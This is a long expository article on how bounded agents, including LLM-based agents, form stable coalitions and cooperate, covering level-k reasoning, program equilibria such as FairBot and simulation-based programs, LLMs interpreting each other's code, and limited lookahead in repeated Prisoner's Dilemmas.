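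The experiment had two agents each from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, with scores for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. In each episode the agents saw a question and the current teams, and one agent could move per round. An episode ended when nobody wanted to move, or after 30 rounds, which counted as unstable. Guo and colleagues ran 400 episodes in each of six conditions, 2,400 in all. Three of the conditions differed only in the prompt:

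| Prompt | Consistency of preferences | Stable episodes | Accuracy on the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.64 | 41.8% | 0.72 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.74 | 58.4% | 0.75 |
| Five steps about teams | 0.86 | 73.2% | 0.81 |

In the five-step prompt, an agent lists each team's abilities, looks for gaps and overlaps, estimates how well each team would do, considers the effort of coordinating, and then states a preference. Removing the step about gaps and overlaps reduced stability the most, by 7.8 percentage points.

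The observed 73.2% is well above the lower limit of 35%, but this is weak support for the theory. The limit depends on a factor of 0.90 that Guo and colleagues measured in their own episodes. Their theory guarantees only about 0.38 for that factor, which would reduce the limit to about 14%. For the direct question, replacing 0.86 with 0.64 gives a limit of about 8%, compared with an observed rate of 41.8%. Results could vary a great deal without falling below limits this low.

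### What the formula predicts

Guo and colleagues also publish the formula for a team's value, so anyone can check which partitions should have been stable. For a team of k agents,

value = average of the team's best scores in the three skills − 0.15 × k^1.3

The last term is the coordination cost, and the members share the value equally. Agent 1, a GPT-4 agent, scores 0.68, 0.73 and 0.76 on the skills, an average of 0.72. The coordination cost is 0.15 for an agent working alone, so Agent 1 gets about 0.57 by itself. For a pair, the cost is about 0.37. Even a pair with the best score of any agent in every skill would average 0.76, leaving 0.39 to share, or less than 0.2 each. Larger teams do even worse.

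The same holds for the other five agents. The weakest gets about 0.51 alone, so each loses more than 0.3 by joining any team. This loss exceeds even Llama 3's threshold of 0.22, so by the study's definition, all six should reliably prefer to work alone. The only Nash-stable partition is the one with no teams.

The agents instead formed teams that averaged 2.1 members. In one episode, which Guo and colleagues present as a success, agent 1 joined agents 2 and 3 because their skills complemented its own, but by the formula its share fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The study also tested a greedy rule, under which each agent makes the move that gives it the highest immediate share. That rule should have left every agent on its own and produced a stable result every time, but the reported stability rate is 52.1%.

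The smallest reported difference between shares doesn't match the formula either. Under the formula, agent 1 would get 0.182 with agent 2 and 0.185 with agent 3, a difference of about 0.003, but the paper reports 0.08. Either the experiment used values other than the published ones, or the agents and the stability check made little use of them.

Guo and colleagues tested stability by asking each agent, at the end of an episode, whether it would rather be in any of the other teams or alone. They asked each question three times and took the majority answer, but they did not compare the answers with the computed values. A model that always answered "stay" would pass this test with every partition, including the worst one. The 73.2% therefore measures how consistently the agents stated their preferences, not whether the teams were worth joining.

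Guo and colleagues conclude that stability depends mainly on consistency, which alone accounted for almost all the variation in stability across five conditions. This relationship is less surprising when both measures come from asking the agents what they prefer.

The accuracy figures are better evidence that the five-step prompt improved the teams, because they measure answers against the truth. But they leave out the resources used for coordination, and accuracy doesn't always rise with stability. All-Claude teams were stable in 81.2% of episodes and had an accuracy of 0.74, while the mixed teams were less stable but more accurate.

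All three models date from 2024, and today's models are much stronger, so their thresholds are a poor guide to current agents. Guo and colleagues expect newer models to be more consistent and their teams more stable, but did not test any. Researchers who repeat the experiment should compute the shares separately and count a partition as stable only if no agent would gain by moving.

### When members hold different estimates

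So far A and B have made the same mistake. More often, each firm will have its own estimate, based on its own data and software. Pantazis and colleagues study agents that each hold a private sample of past conditions. They use a cautious test, in which an alliance is stable only if every group within it receives at least the highest value that any member of that group has seen. If A has a record of one December day on which AB would have earned 13, A and B must together receive at least 13, even though B has no such record and the two could leave only if B agreed.

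The paper then gives a formula for an upper limit on the risk that some group will want to leave under new conditions. Suppose each of the three firms has records from 1,000 independent days, and the value of the full alliance is certain. The risk for a single chosen division is then at most about 3.7%, with 95% confidence. With 100 days each, the limit is 29%. The limit is the sum of the risks from each firm's data, so 20 firms at 2% each would give a limit of 40%.

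If the estimates differ, the firms can also try to settle on one before they bargain. *Collaborative game specification* (Clifton, 2021) proposes this for AI systems, which would report their private models of the situation, combine them into a common model, and use it to reach an agreement. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* describes the underlying problem that agents can't be expected to start from the same beliefs, and that conflicting beliefs can lead to bad outcomes for everyone.

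Suppose A and B estimate v(AB) at 13 and C estimates it at 12. If all three use the average, 12.5, the Shapley shares of A, B and C become 6.75, 5.75 and 2.5. A and B together then receive exactly 12.5, so they have nothing to gain by leaving, and the alliance survives. But if A and B still privately believe v(AB) is 13, they will want to leave. They have a good reason to accept the average if they think C's estimate is as reliable as theirs.

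Clifton's simulation uses the game of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way but the worst outcome comes when neither does. Two firms that want the same loading bay at the same time are in this position. Each agent sees the payoffs with some random error, and by default it plays the equilibrium with the highest total payoff in the version it sees. The errors often lead the two agents to different equilibria, and in a quarter of cases both refuse to give way. If they average the payoffs they report and both use the result, they choose the same equilibrium, so only one gives way.

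The agents then have a reason to misreport. If everyone knows that v(AB) is 12, A and B can report 13, which raises the average to 12.5 and gives them 12.5 instead of 12.33. C can report 11 to cancel this out. In Clifton's scheme, an agent refuses to combine the models if the two reports are too far apart, since a large gap suggests the other side is lying.

The firms will sometimes reject honest reports, because honest estimates can also be far apart. Suppose the two sides' errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the firms refuse whenever their reports differ by more than 1, they will reject about 16% of honest pairs of reports. With a limit of 2 they will reject only about 0.5%, but A and B can exaggerate by more before C objects. Clifton accepts that agents who deter lying in this way will sometimes fail to agree on a model.

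Clifton set the limit at 8σ (σ is the scale of the noise) by trial and error and ran the simulation 1,000 times with σ = 0.5. Each agent's developer chose how far the agent would distort its report, up to σ, and these choices had a single equilibrium. If the errors were normal with standard deviation σ, even two agents that distorted by the maximum would exceed the limit in fewer than one run in 50,000. The simulation therefore shows how the procedure works when lies are small, but it hardly tests whether refusal deters large lies.

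Verification would reduce the need for refusal. If C can inspect the route plan behind A and B's figure, they can't simply inflate the figure. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, by Di Giovanni and Clifton, studies private information among computer agents that are transparent to each other. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the agents know all the payoffs.

Clifton also warns that a common model can still lead to conflict. The agents may agree on a model in which fighting is sometimes the best choice, or one that leaves out an important risk. Averaging helps only with errors that differ between the firms. If all three use the same routing software and it overvalues AB by 1, they will agree on 13. The Shapley shares then give A and B 12.67 together, so they leave because they expect 13 on their own.

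## Predicting a partner who is also predicting you

Firms that agree on what every alliance is worth can still fail to form one, because each has to predict what the other will do. Suppose firms A and B could open a shared depot. Each gets 4 if both commit vans to it. A firm that commits alone gets 0, and a firm that keeps to its own routes gets 3 whatever the other does.

| | B joins | B works alone |
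|---|---|---|
| A joins | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A works alone | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A should join if it thinks B will join with a probability above 3/4, because joining is then worth more than 3. But B applies the same test to A, so A's forecast of B depends on B's forecast of A, which depends on A's forecast of B, and so on without end. The payoffs don't settle what the firms should do, because both joining and both staying away are right if each firm expects the other to make that choice. A has to stop this reasoning at some point, and where it stops can decide whether the alliance forms.

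### Starting from a simple player

Level-k reasoning ends the regress with an imaginary level-0 player, who acts from habit or at random without thinking about anyone else. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. An agent reasons through as many levels as its computation allows.

Suppose A assumes that a level-0 firm joins half the time. A level-1 firm then expects 0.5 × 4 = 2 from joining, so it works alone for 3. A level-2 firm expects its partner to work alone, in which case joining would earn it nothing, so it works alone too, as does every firm at a higher level. If A instead assumes that a level-0 firm joins 80% of the time, a level-1 firm expects 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 from joining, so it joins. A level-2 firm then expects its partner to join and does the same, as does every firm at a higher level.

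Here the assumption about the simplest player determines the choice at every higher level, so a firm that reasons to level 100 gets the same answer as one that stops at level 1. Each level's choice depends only on the level below, so A can stop as soon as two consecutive levels choose the same action. It would do better to spend the remaining time finding out how often firms like B actually join. It can also check whether a plausible change in the starting assumption reverses its choice, which in this case happens at 75%.

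Reasoning through more levels can make the answer less reliable. Suppose firms A and B share a loading bay, and each wants to use it when the other is away. If a level-0 firm comes in the morning 60% of the time, a level-1 firm comes in the afternoon, a level-2 firm comes in the morning, and the answer keeps alternating with each level. Two firms that reason to the same level above 0 therefore always arrive at the same time.

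In other games, the starting assumption about level-0 players matters less at higher levels. In the beauty contest, which economists use to test these models, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, level 1 picks 33.3, level 2 picks 22.2, and level 10 picks 0.9. If they average 80 instead, level 10 picks 1.4, which is almost the same. But level 10 doesn't usually win. In a crowd split equally between levels 0, 1 and 2, with level 0 averaging 50, the overall average is 35.2 and the target is 23.5, so level 2 wins.

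A level-10 player loses here because it expects everyone else to be at level 9. Cognitive hierarchy models partly correct this by letting each player expect a mixture of all the levels below its own, but the player still needs to know the mixture. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues, 2026) studies players who see a skewed sample of the population, such as the part of a leaderboard nearest their own rank. In the paper's model, a level-k player gives a level-h player a weight of p^(k−h) times its true share of the population, where p is 1 if the sample is representative and smaller if it isn't. If levels follow a Poisson distribution, as is usually assumed, everyone acts as if the distribution's mean were 1/p times its true value, or twice the true value when p = 0.5.

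Thinking harder doesn't remove this error, because the player is reasoning correctly from mistaken beliefs about the other players. Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that the deepest reasoners can then lose to moderate ones. This also happens in their simulations, where agents see only a noisy leaderboard of past actions.

### Keeping several models of one partner

A can hold several models of B, give each a probability, and revise the probabilities as B acts. Some of these models may contain models of A. Varkey and Gmytrasiewicz built bargaining agents of this kind in *Resource Bounded Decision-Theoretic Bargaining with Finite Interactive Epistemologies*. A seller names a series of falling prices, the buyer accepts or refuses each one, and delay shrinks the gain for both. The simplest buyer accepts any price that leaves it at least a fixed profit. A level-1 seller has beliefs about which simple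 buyer it faces, and a level-2 seller has beliefs about buyers who are forming beliefs about sellers.

With n possible prices, a level-1 seller that considers every falling series of prices must examine 2^n of them, or about a million when n is 20. For a level-2 seller, the computation needed to solve every possible state of belief in advance grows doubly exponentially, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. Varkey and Gmytrasiewicz reduce the computation by using fewer, more widely spaced prices. Going from 46 possible prices to 10 cuts the number of series from about 70 trillion to 1,024, though the best price may lie between two that remain. Storing and reusing the solution for each state of belief helps even more when states recur. In one run with 46 prices, the level-2 seller needed only 174 computations.

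All of A's models of B may be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a buyer considers two kinds of seller, and the real seller is neither. The third offer rules out one model. The buyer accepts the fourth, but a fifth would have ruled out the other model too, leaving the buyer with no way to predict the seller. Varkey and Gmytrasiewicz therefore add a model of a seller that picks its next price at random. Every offer is possible under that model, so the buyer can never rule it out. In their second example, the buyer gives the random model a probability of 10% and still accepts a good offer after both specific models fail. If A comes to rely on its random model, it has learned that its other models were wrong.

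### Programs that run each other

Adding levels of reasoning never produces cooperation in the parcel-carrying Prisoner's Dilemma, because a firm at any level above 0 defects. Each firm gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The result can change if the firms act through software and each program can read the other before it chooses.

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither owner could do better by submitting a different one. In the simplest cooperative example, both owners submit a program that cooperates if the partner's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If A submits this program, B gets 3 by submitting it too and at most 1 by submitting anything else. But Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*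 that adding one comment to B's code, or writing the same program in another language, would make both programs defect.

A could instead run B's program to see what it does. But if B's program works the same way, it runs A's program, which runs B's program again, and neither ever returns an answer.

Caspar Oesterheld published a remedy in 2019 and describes it again in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022). The program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the partner's program and copies the result. When two such programs meet, they simulate each other in a chain that continues until one simulation cooperates outright. Each program in the chain then copies the result of the one it was running, so both firms cooperate with certainty.

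With ε = 0.1, the chain has 10 levels on average. If B submits a program that always defects, A's program cooperates a tenth of the time and defects otherwise. B gets 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, less than half of the 3 it would have earned by cooperating. A gets 0.9, compared with 1 if it had simply defected. A smaller ε gives a defector less but requires more simulation:

| ε | Average number of levels | A constant defector gets | The program gets against it |
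|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

When ε is large, a program that defects occasionally can do better against A's program than one that always defects. At ε = 0.4, a program that cooperates at random with probability 5/6 would get about 3.02, slightly more than the 3 from mutual cooperation, because A's program cooperates with it 90% of the time. A constant defector would get only 2.6. With these payoffs, full cooperation is B's best reply only if ε is 1/3 or less. Oesterheld gives a limit of 2/3, but for a version of the dilemma in which a lone defector gets 4.

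In practice, A's program also needs a time limit. If it stops after 50 levels and defects, two programs that would otherwise cooperate will fail to do so about once in 200 attempts. If it cooperates at the limit instead, B can submit a program that stalls until A's limit has passed and then defects. Defecting at the limit is safer, and it rarely prevents cooperation as long as the limit is several times 1/ε.

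### Why a third firm can stop the programs halting

With three firms, A's program has to simulate both B's and C's, and each of those simulations runs two more. Each simulation ends without starting others with probability ε and otherwise starts two, so it starts 2 − 2ε on average. When ε is 0.1, that average is 1.8, and ten levels down there are about 357 simulations on average. The simulations die out only about 11% of the time, and otherwise the program never finishes. An ε of 0.5 or more would make them stop, but then a firm that always defected would earn as much as one that cooperated, even in the two-firm game.

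A could simulate just one partner, chosen at random. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explains why this isn't always enough. Suppose A simulates B and sees it defect. B may have defected only because it had simulated C and seen C defect, so A doesn't know whether to punish B or C.

Their solution gives all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, the count is 2. A's program then runs all three programs on the list starting at 0.35, where the count is 1, and again on the list starting at 0.04, where it is 0. A program with a count of 0 acts at once. Every simulation gets a shorter list than the program that started it, so the process has to end. Each program then responds to what the others did at the lower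 counts, much as a player in a repeated game responds to earlier rounds.

Programs that eventually halt can still take a long time to do so. With three firms, a count of 9, which is the average for ε = 0.1, leads to 262,143 simulations, and the expected running time is infinite. But only 27 of these simulations are distinct. Cooper and colleagues show that if the programs store their results, the expected running time is finite and grows only as a fixed power of 1/ε.

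The programs would still halt if each had its own private list, but they could not coordinate a punishment. In one of the paper's examples, three pirates can share 30 gold pieces equally. A pirate who cheats gets 14, unless both of the others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose one pirate's program cheats at random three quarters of the time. The other two programs each detect the cheating three quarters of the time, but independently, so both hire lawyers only 56% of the time. The cheating pirate averages 10.75 pieces if the others respond by hiring lawyers and 10.66 if they respond by cheating too, both more than the 10 from sharing equally. With a shared list, the other two programs would run the same simulations and respond together.

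### Searching for a proof

A program can also reason about its partner's code without running it. FairBot, a program that Critch studies, looks for a mathematical proof, at most k characters long, that its partner will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a partner that defects, so nobody can exploit it.

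Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This is counterintuitive because each copy is searching for a proof that the other will cooperate, so it seems that both should reach the limit, find nothing and defect. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and all of them either got it wrong or gave an invalid argument.

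The reason is Löb's theorem. If a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. *Math for AI safety* (2026) relates the theorem to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Let the statement be "both copies of FairBot cooperate". If it had a proof, each copy would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this implication from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both copies cooperate without following the regress to its end.

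The original theorem allows proofs of any length, but a real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point. Critch proved a version that limits proof length. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two copies of FairBot with limit k cooperate".

If the system proves, for every k, that p(k) is true whenever p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

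The allowance f(k) must grow fast enough with k to leave space for proofs about proofs. If the space needed is proportional to the length of the original proof, as Critch expects for real systems, f(k) only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k.

The cooperation theorem that follows covers any two programs, identical or not, that cooperate whenever they find a proof that the partner will cooperate with them. Both must have search limits above some threshold, and each must allow extra proof length for a longer partner program. For a partner with ℓ characters of code, allowing more than 6ℓ² extra characters is enough under the same assumption about the resources required. For a 10,000-character program, 6ℓ² is 600 million characters.

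The theorem establishes that a threshold exists but not how large it is, so A can't tell from it whether its own limit is high enough. A also can't find long proofs by trying every possibility, because 50 symbols can form about 10^170 strings of just 100 characters. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe the search as finite but computationally impractical. Instead of running it, they prove how each pair of programs would behave and check the results in Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs. Their formalization has about 159,000 lines, mostly written by Claude models over about two months. A firm could use such results to choose a design in advance, but its program would still need a practical way to find proofs when it met a new partner.

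### Different designs may not cooperate

Two firms will rarely submit the same design. Oesterheld shows that the simulating program cooperates with FairBot and two of its variants, and that all of these programs cooperate with one another. The copy-checking program cooperates with none of them.

PrudentBot, one of the variants, is another exception because it also requires proof that the partner would punish a constant defector. A simulating program with ε = 0.1 punishes a defector only 90% of the time, because the same ε that makes it halt also makes it cooperate the other 10%. If PrudentBot requires a 95% chance of punishment, it defects, and the simulating program then defects 90% of the time in return.

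Some designs that sound friendlier do worse. One is a trusting program that cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect. Duclaux and colleagues show that when this program meets FairBot, it cooperates and FairBot defects. In the parcel game, the trusting firm gets 0 and its partner gets 5. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other, and turns every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore do opposite things when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. Two FairBots cooperate when their limits are large enough, so the same swap shows that two trusting programs with such limits defect against each other.

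A program with a limited search can also fail to recognize a partner that will cooperate. Suppose B's program cooperates with everyone except one particular program, which it identifies by searching for a proof. When it meets A's FairBot, its search fails and it cooperates. But FairBot can predict this only by proving that B's search fails, and Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof can need more characters than B's search allowed. Both programs cooperate if the proof fits within FairBot's limit; otherwise, FairBot defects even though B's program cooperates. Which happens depends on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. In the unlimited version, a program can avoid this difficulty by using a stronger proof system, but a program with a limit can only raise that limit.

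Compatible programs make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither firm gains by changing its program alone. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight program designs in which the more successful designs spread. The share of sampled populations that ended in full cooperation was 95.9% if the proofs in doubt fit within the limit and 100% if they don't. These figures depend on which programs are in the population at the start, but they suggest that conditional cooperators can take over without anyone coordinating them.

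### Code that the partner cannot see or trust

All of these methods assume that A can see B's program and that B will run the program it has shown. If B can show one program and run another, A learns nothing from the code. More generally, Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change what its program does without changing what its partner observes, the only stable outcomes in fixed strategies are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means joint defection. Testing B's program on sample cases isn't enough, because B can submit a program that behaves well on those cases and differently on others.

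Partial information about a partner can still help programs cooperate. In the same paper's simulations, programs received only a signal about which partner they faced, and cooperated if that partner was likely enough to be suitable. Cooperation rose as the signal became more informative, apart from small reversals when it contained very little information. But programs that rely on a signal can be exploited, unlike FairBot with full access to its partner's code.

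The firms could ask a third party to run both programs, or use smart contracts, which execute publicly visible code. Either would prevent substitution, but a smart contract would still reveal A's acceptance threshold.

Visible code may also be unreadable. Many agents run on neural networks, and Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that a partner can't usefully read one because it consists of millions of numbers with no obvious meaning, and different sets of numbers can produce the same behavior. Proving anything about a network's output may be impossible in practice. Running the network is easier, which is the main advantage of simulation over proof, but A needs a copy of B's network and enough computing power to run it repeatedly.

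### Language models as readers

Lin and colleagues propose that agents write their strategies as ordinary code and use language models to interpret each other's. A language model can answer in seconds, but its answer isn't guaranteed to be correct, as a proof would be. The method's usefulness depends on how often the model misreads the code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured this in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* with 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Twelve models predicted whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and class names, and 84.2% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The models therefore relied mainly on the programs' logic, though they did worse on programs that act partly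 at random, as Oesterheld's does.

B would have a good reason to cooperate if A's model had an error rate of 12%. Suppose A cooperates whenever its model classifies B's program as cooperative, and the model is equally likely to misclassify a cooperative program as a defecting one. B gets 0.88 × 3 = 2.64 by cooperating and 0.12 × 5 + 0.88 × 1 = 1.48 by defecting. Cooperating is better for B as long as the error rate is below 2/7, or about 29%.

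However, the test leaves out the two hardest parts of A's problem. The programs came from a public library, and nobody had written them to fool a reader. The models also only had to predict how each program would treat an unconditional cooperator, whereas A has to predict how B's program will treat a program that is reading it in turn. Newer models would probably score higher, but that wouldn't show that they can handle the regress.

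In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents running the model Kimi K2 write programs that played each other. Each agent could see its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. Over ten rounds of writing, the programs themselves inspected the opponent's code most in the first round and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple rules that react to past moves, such as tit for tat. Still, 90.1% of the later programs showed a response to the opponent's previous one, so the agents were still reading code, but between games. This avoids the regress because each agent studies a program its opponent has already finished, though the opponent may have changed it since.

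Earlier attempts to write programs that analyze each other went badly. In a 2013 tournament described by Glass (2026) in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Glass replaces the code with strategies written in plain English. A language model reads both players' strategies and decides whether one player shares a sum equally with the other or takes it all.

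One of the nine strategies, Mirror, shares with a partner if and only if the partner would share with it. When two Mirrors meet, their instructions are consistent with both sharing and with both taking. This is the same regress as in the depot game, and their instructions don't resolve it. Claude Opus 4.6 chose to share in this pairing, as did GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which agreed with Opus on 79 and 78 of the 81 pairings, respectively. Mirror finished first in the tournament.

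The model's tendency to share resolves the regress here, as the assumption about level 0 and the ε in Oesterheld's program do in their cases. Glass notes that this tendency is a property of the judge, not of either strategy. In the tournament a single model judged both sides, so they always had the same default. Two firms that use different models may have different defaults. If A's model defaults to joining in the depot game and B's defaults to staying away, A commits its vans alone and gets 0.

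## Choosing how far ahead to look

A and B decide about the depot only once. When they carry each other's parcels every night, each choice also affects how the other firm behaves later, so A has to decide how many rounds ahead to consider, which is called its lookahead. Every extra round doubles the number of plans A could make, and 100 rounds allow about 10^30. With a short lookahead, A avoids considering nearly all of these plans, but this can either destroy or preserve cooperation, depending on the partner.

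### One round, two rounds, a hundred

Suppose the firms play their parcel-carrying Prisoner's Dilemma 100 times. In each round, they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. B plays grim trigger, which means it cooperates until A defects and then defects in every later round.

If A looks one round ahead, it compares 5 for defecting with 3 for cooperating, and defects. If it looks two rounds ahead, its best plan is to cooperate now and defect in the next round, which earns 3 + 5 = 8. Defecting now would earn only 5 + 1 = 6, so A cooperates. In the next round A looks two rounds ahead again and postpones defecting, and it keeps doing this until round 100, the last round, when it defects.

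| A's lookahead | B's behavior | A's choice in round 1 | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | grim trigger | defect | 104 |
| 2 rounds | grim trigger | cooperate | 302 |
| 100 rounds | grim trigger | cooperate | 302 |
| 100 rounds | also looks 100 rounds ahead | defect | 100 |

Against grim trigger, looking two rounds ahead is as good as looking 100 rounds ahead. Full lookahead does harm only in the last row, where B is a different kind of partner.

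The first three rows assume that B follows grim trigger whatever happens, that A knows this, and that B notices a breach before the next round. A makes a new plan every round, gives equal weight to the rounds within its lookahead and ignores later ones. It also knows when it has reached round 100.

The last row assumes that both firms know the payoffs and the number of rounds, can calculate ahead to the last round, and care only about their own totals. It also assumes that neither firm can be punished for a breach through a contract, a third party or later dealings. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that each firm knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

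Under these assumptions, backward induction leads both firms to defect from the start. No rounds follow round 100, so both defect in it. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect in round 99 as well, and the same argument applies to every earlier round.

Each step back needs another layer of belief. To defect in round 99, A has to expect B to defect in round 100 whatever happens. To defect in round 98, A has to believe that B expects A to do the same. The argument needs 99 such layers to reach round 1, but in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Abraham Neyman shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible in equilibrium.

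People don't usually follow the argument to its conclusion either. *Three steps ahead* (Heller, 2015) cites ten-round experiments by Selten and Stoecker in which players usually cooperated for the first six rounds and began to defect only in the last four.

### Players who cannot count the rounds

To use backward induction, an agent must know which round it is in, and keeping track takes memory. Neyman used this fact in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). His players strictly maximize their payoffs, but they must play through finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states. Each state prescribes a move, and the partner's move determines the next state. Grim trigger needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

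Tillett's *Bounded Rationality in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the simplest case, where neither machine has as many states as there are rounds. Suppose B submits grim trigger. A can earn more than 300 only by cooperating 99 times and then defecting. Defecting in round 99 earns exactly 300, and defecting earlier earns less. But a machine that cooperates exactly 99 times needs a different state for each of those rounds, because if it returned to an earlier state while B was still cooperating, it would repeat the same loop forever and never defect. It also needs a state for defecting, which makes 100. So if both machines are limited to 99 states, two grim triggers are in equilibrium.

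Neyman's theorem covers much larger machines. Neyman's survey *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* gives the conditions, where T is the number of rounds and k is any positive whole number:

If T is large enough and both machines have from T^(1/k) to T^k states, some equilibrium gives each player an average payoff within 1/k of the payoff from constant cooperation.

For k = 2 and 10,000 rounds, the machines could have between 100 and 100 million states, and each player would average at least 2.5 a round in an equilibrium where the players choose their machines partly at random. The theorem holds when the number of rounds is large enough, but it doesn't establish that 10,000 is enough.

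The result no longer holds if both machines are large enough. Over 100 rounds there are about 10^30 possible histories of a partner's moves. A machine with a state for each history can carry out any strategy, so the players act as they would in the unrestricted game and defect in every round. Neyman also shows that the result holds when only the smaller machine is limited, provided its size grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds.

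A 100-million-state machine can easily count to 10,000, so something else has to keep it from defecting at the end. Mor and Rosenschein point out in *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* that cooperative equilibria for such machines usually make the players follow a pattern so complicated that it uses up their memory. They object that a little noise would make the pattern collapse.

### Players who run out of time

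Mor and Rosenschein limit time instead. Their game lasts for N ticks of a clock. At each tick, the players receive the usual payoffs if both have moved, and nothing if either is still computing. Each comparison a player makes takes at least one tick. Grim trigger needs only one comparison per round, to check whether the partner cooperated, so it can move at every tick.

To defect at the last tick, A also has to compare a counter with N. This makes A miss a tick, and B treats the pause as a breach and starts defecting. Over 100 ticks, A can then earn at most 98 × 3 + 1 = 295, but it would have earned 300 without counting. Two grim triggers are therefore in equilibrium whenever mutual cooperation gives each agent more than zero.

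The result holds only if the players first learn N when the game begins and have limited memory or design time. Otherwise A could prepare a program for every possible N and start the right one without counting. The time a comparison takes also matters. Today's computers can check a counter in far less than a millionth of a second, so the result doesn't apply to two firms that exchange parcels once a night. It is more relevant to agents that have to respond about as fast as they can compute.

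### Players content with nearly the best payoff

Roy Radner instead assumed that players can calculate to the end of the game but don't change their strategy for a gain smaller than some amount ε. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, apply his idea to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and show that the result depends on when the players assess the gain.

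Suppose A values each round's payoff at 95% of the previous round's. If B plays grim trigger, A's best deviation is to defect in round 100, for a gain of 2. That gain is worth 2 × 0.95^99, or about 0.012, in round 1. If both firms ignore gains below 0.02, they can cooperate throughout. But in round 100 itself, A gives up the full 2 by cooperating. If the firms assess each gain when it becomes available, and ε is below 1, the only stable pair of fixed strategies is again to defect throughout.

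Radner also considered firms that average their payoffs over all the remaining rounds. Suppose they ignore gains of up to 0.1 a round. A gain of 2 from defecting averages no more than that while at least 20 rounds remain, counting the current one, so the firms can cooperate for the first 81 of 100 rounds and defect for the last 19. With a smaller tolerance, they would have to stop cooperating earlier.

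Cooperation can last longer when players choose how much to cooperate rather than whether to cooperate. *Cooperation for pennies* (Conlon, 1996) shows that in smooth games of this kind, a very small tolerance supports full cooperation until very near the end.

### Players who forecast only a few rounds

Philippe Jehiel models limited lookahead directly, in games that have no known last round. In Jehiel's *Limited horizon forecast in repeated alternate games* (1995), two players take turns. Each chooses the action with the highest average payoff over its own horizon, and in equilibrium its forecasts over that horizon are correct. In Jehiel's *Learning to play limited forecast equilibria* (1998), forecasts must be correct even after moves the players don't make. A simple learning process with rare mistakes can lead to these equilibria.

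The parcel example changes if A must forecast its own choices correctly. With a lookahead of two rounds, A kept planning to defect in the next round but never did. If A correctly predicts that it will keep cooperating, it expects 3 + 3 = 6 from cooperating and 5 + 1 = 6 from defecting, so it no longer has a reason to prefer either. With a lookahead of three, it expects 9 from cooperating and 7 from defecting, so it prefers to cooperate.

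Jehiel's *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation* (2001) models players whose assessments of their future payoffs vary at random with their state of mind. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, their limited foresight sometimes leads to constant cooperation and never to constant defection. Jehiel's *Repeated Games and Limited Forecasting* (1998) suggests that patience may make cooperation harder when players have only a vague idea of what lies beyond their horizon, whereas in standard theory patience makes it easier.

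### Why cooperation is possible but not certain

Jehiel's 2001 result is unusual in excluding constant defection. In the models of Neyman, Radner, and Mor and Rosenschein, two players who always defect are also in equilibrium. A machine that always defects needs only one state, so a memory limit doesn't rule it out. As the game gets longer, the average equilibrium payoffs for Neyman's machines expand to include every feasible pair that gives each player at least 1, the payoff it can guarantee itself by defecting. Because these models allow both cooperation and defection in equilibrium, A can use their theorems to check that an agreement to cooperate would be stable, but it still needs evidence that B will cooperate.

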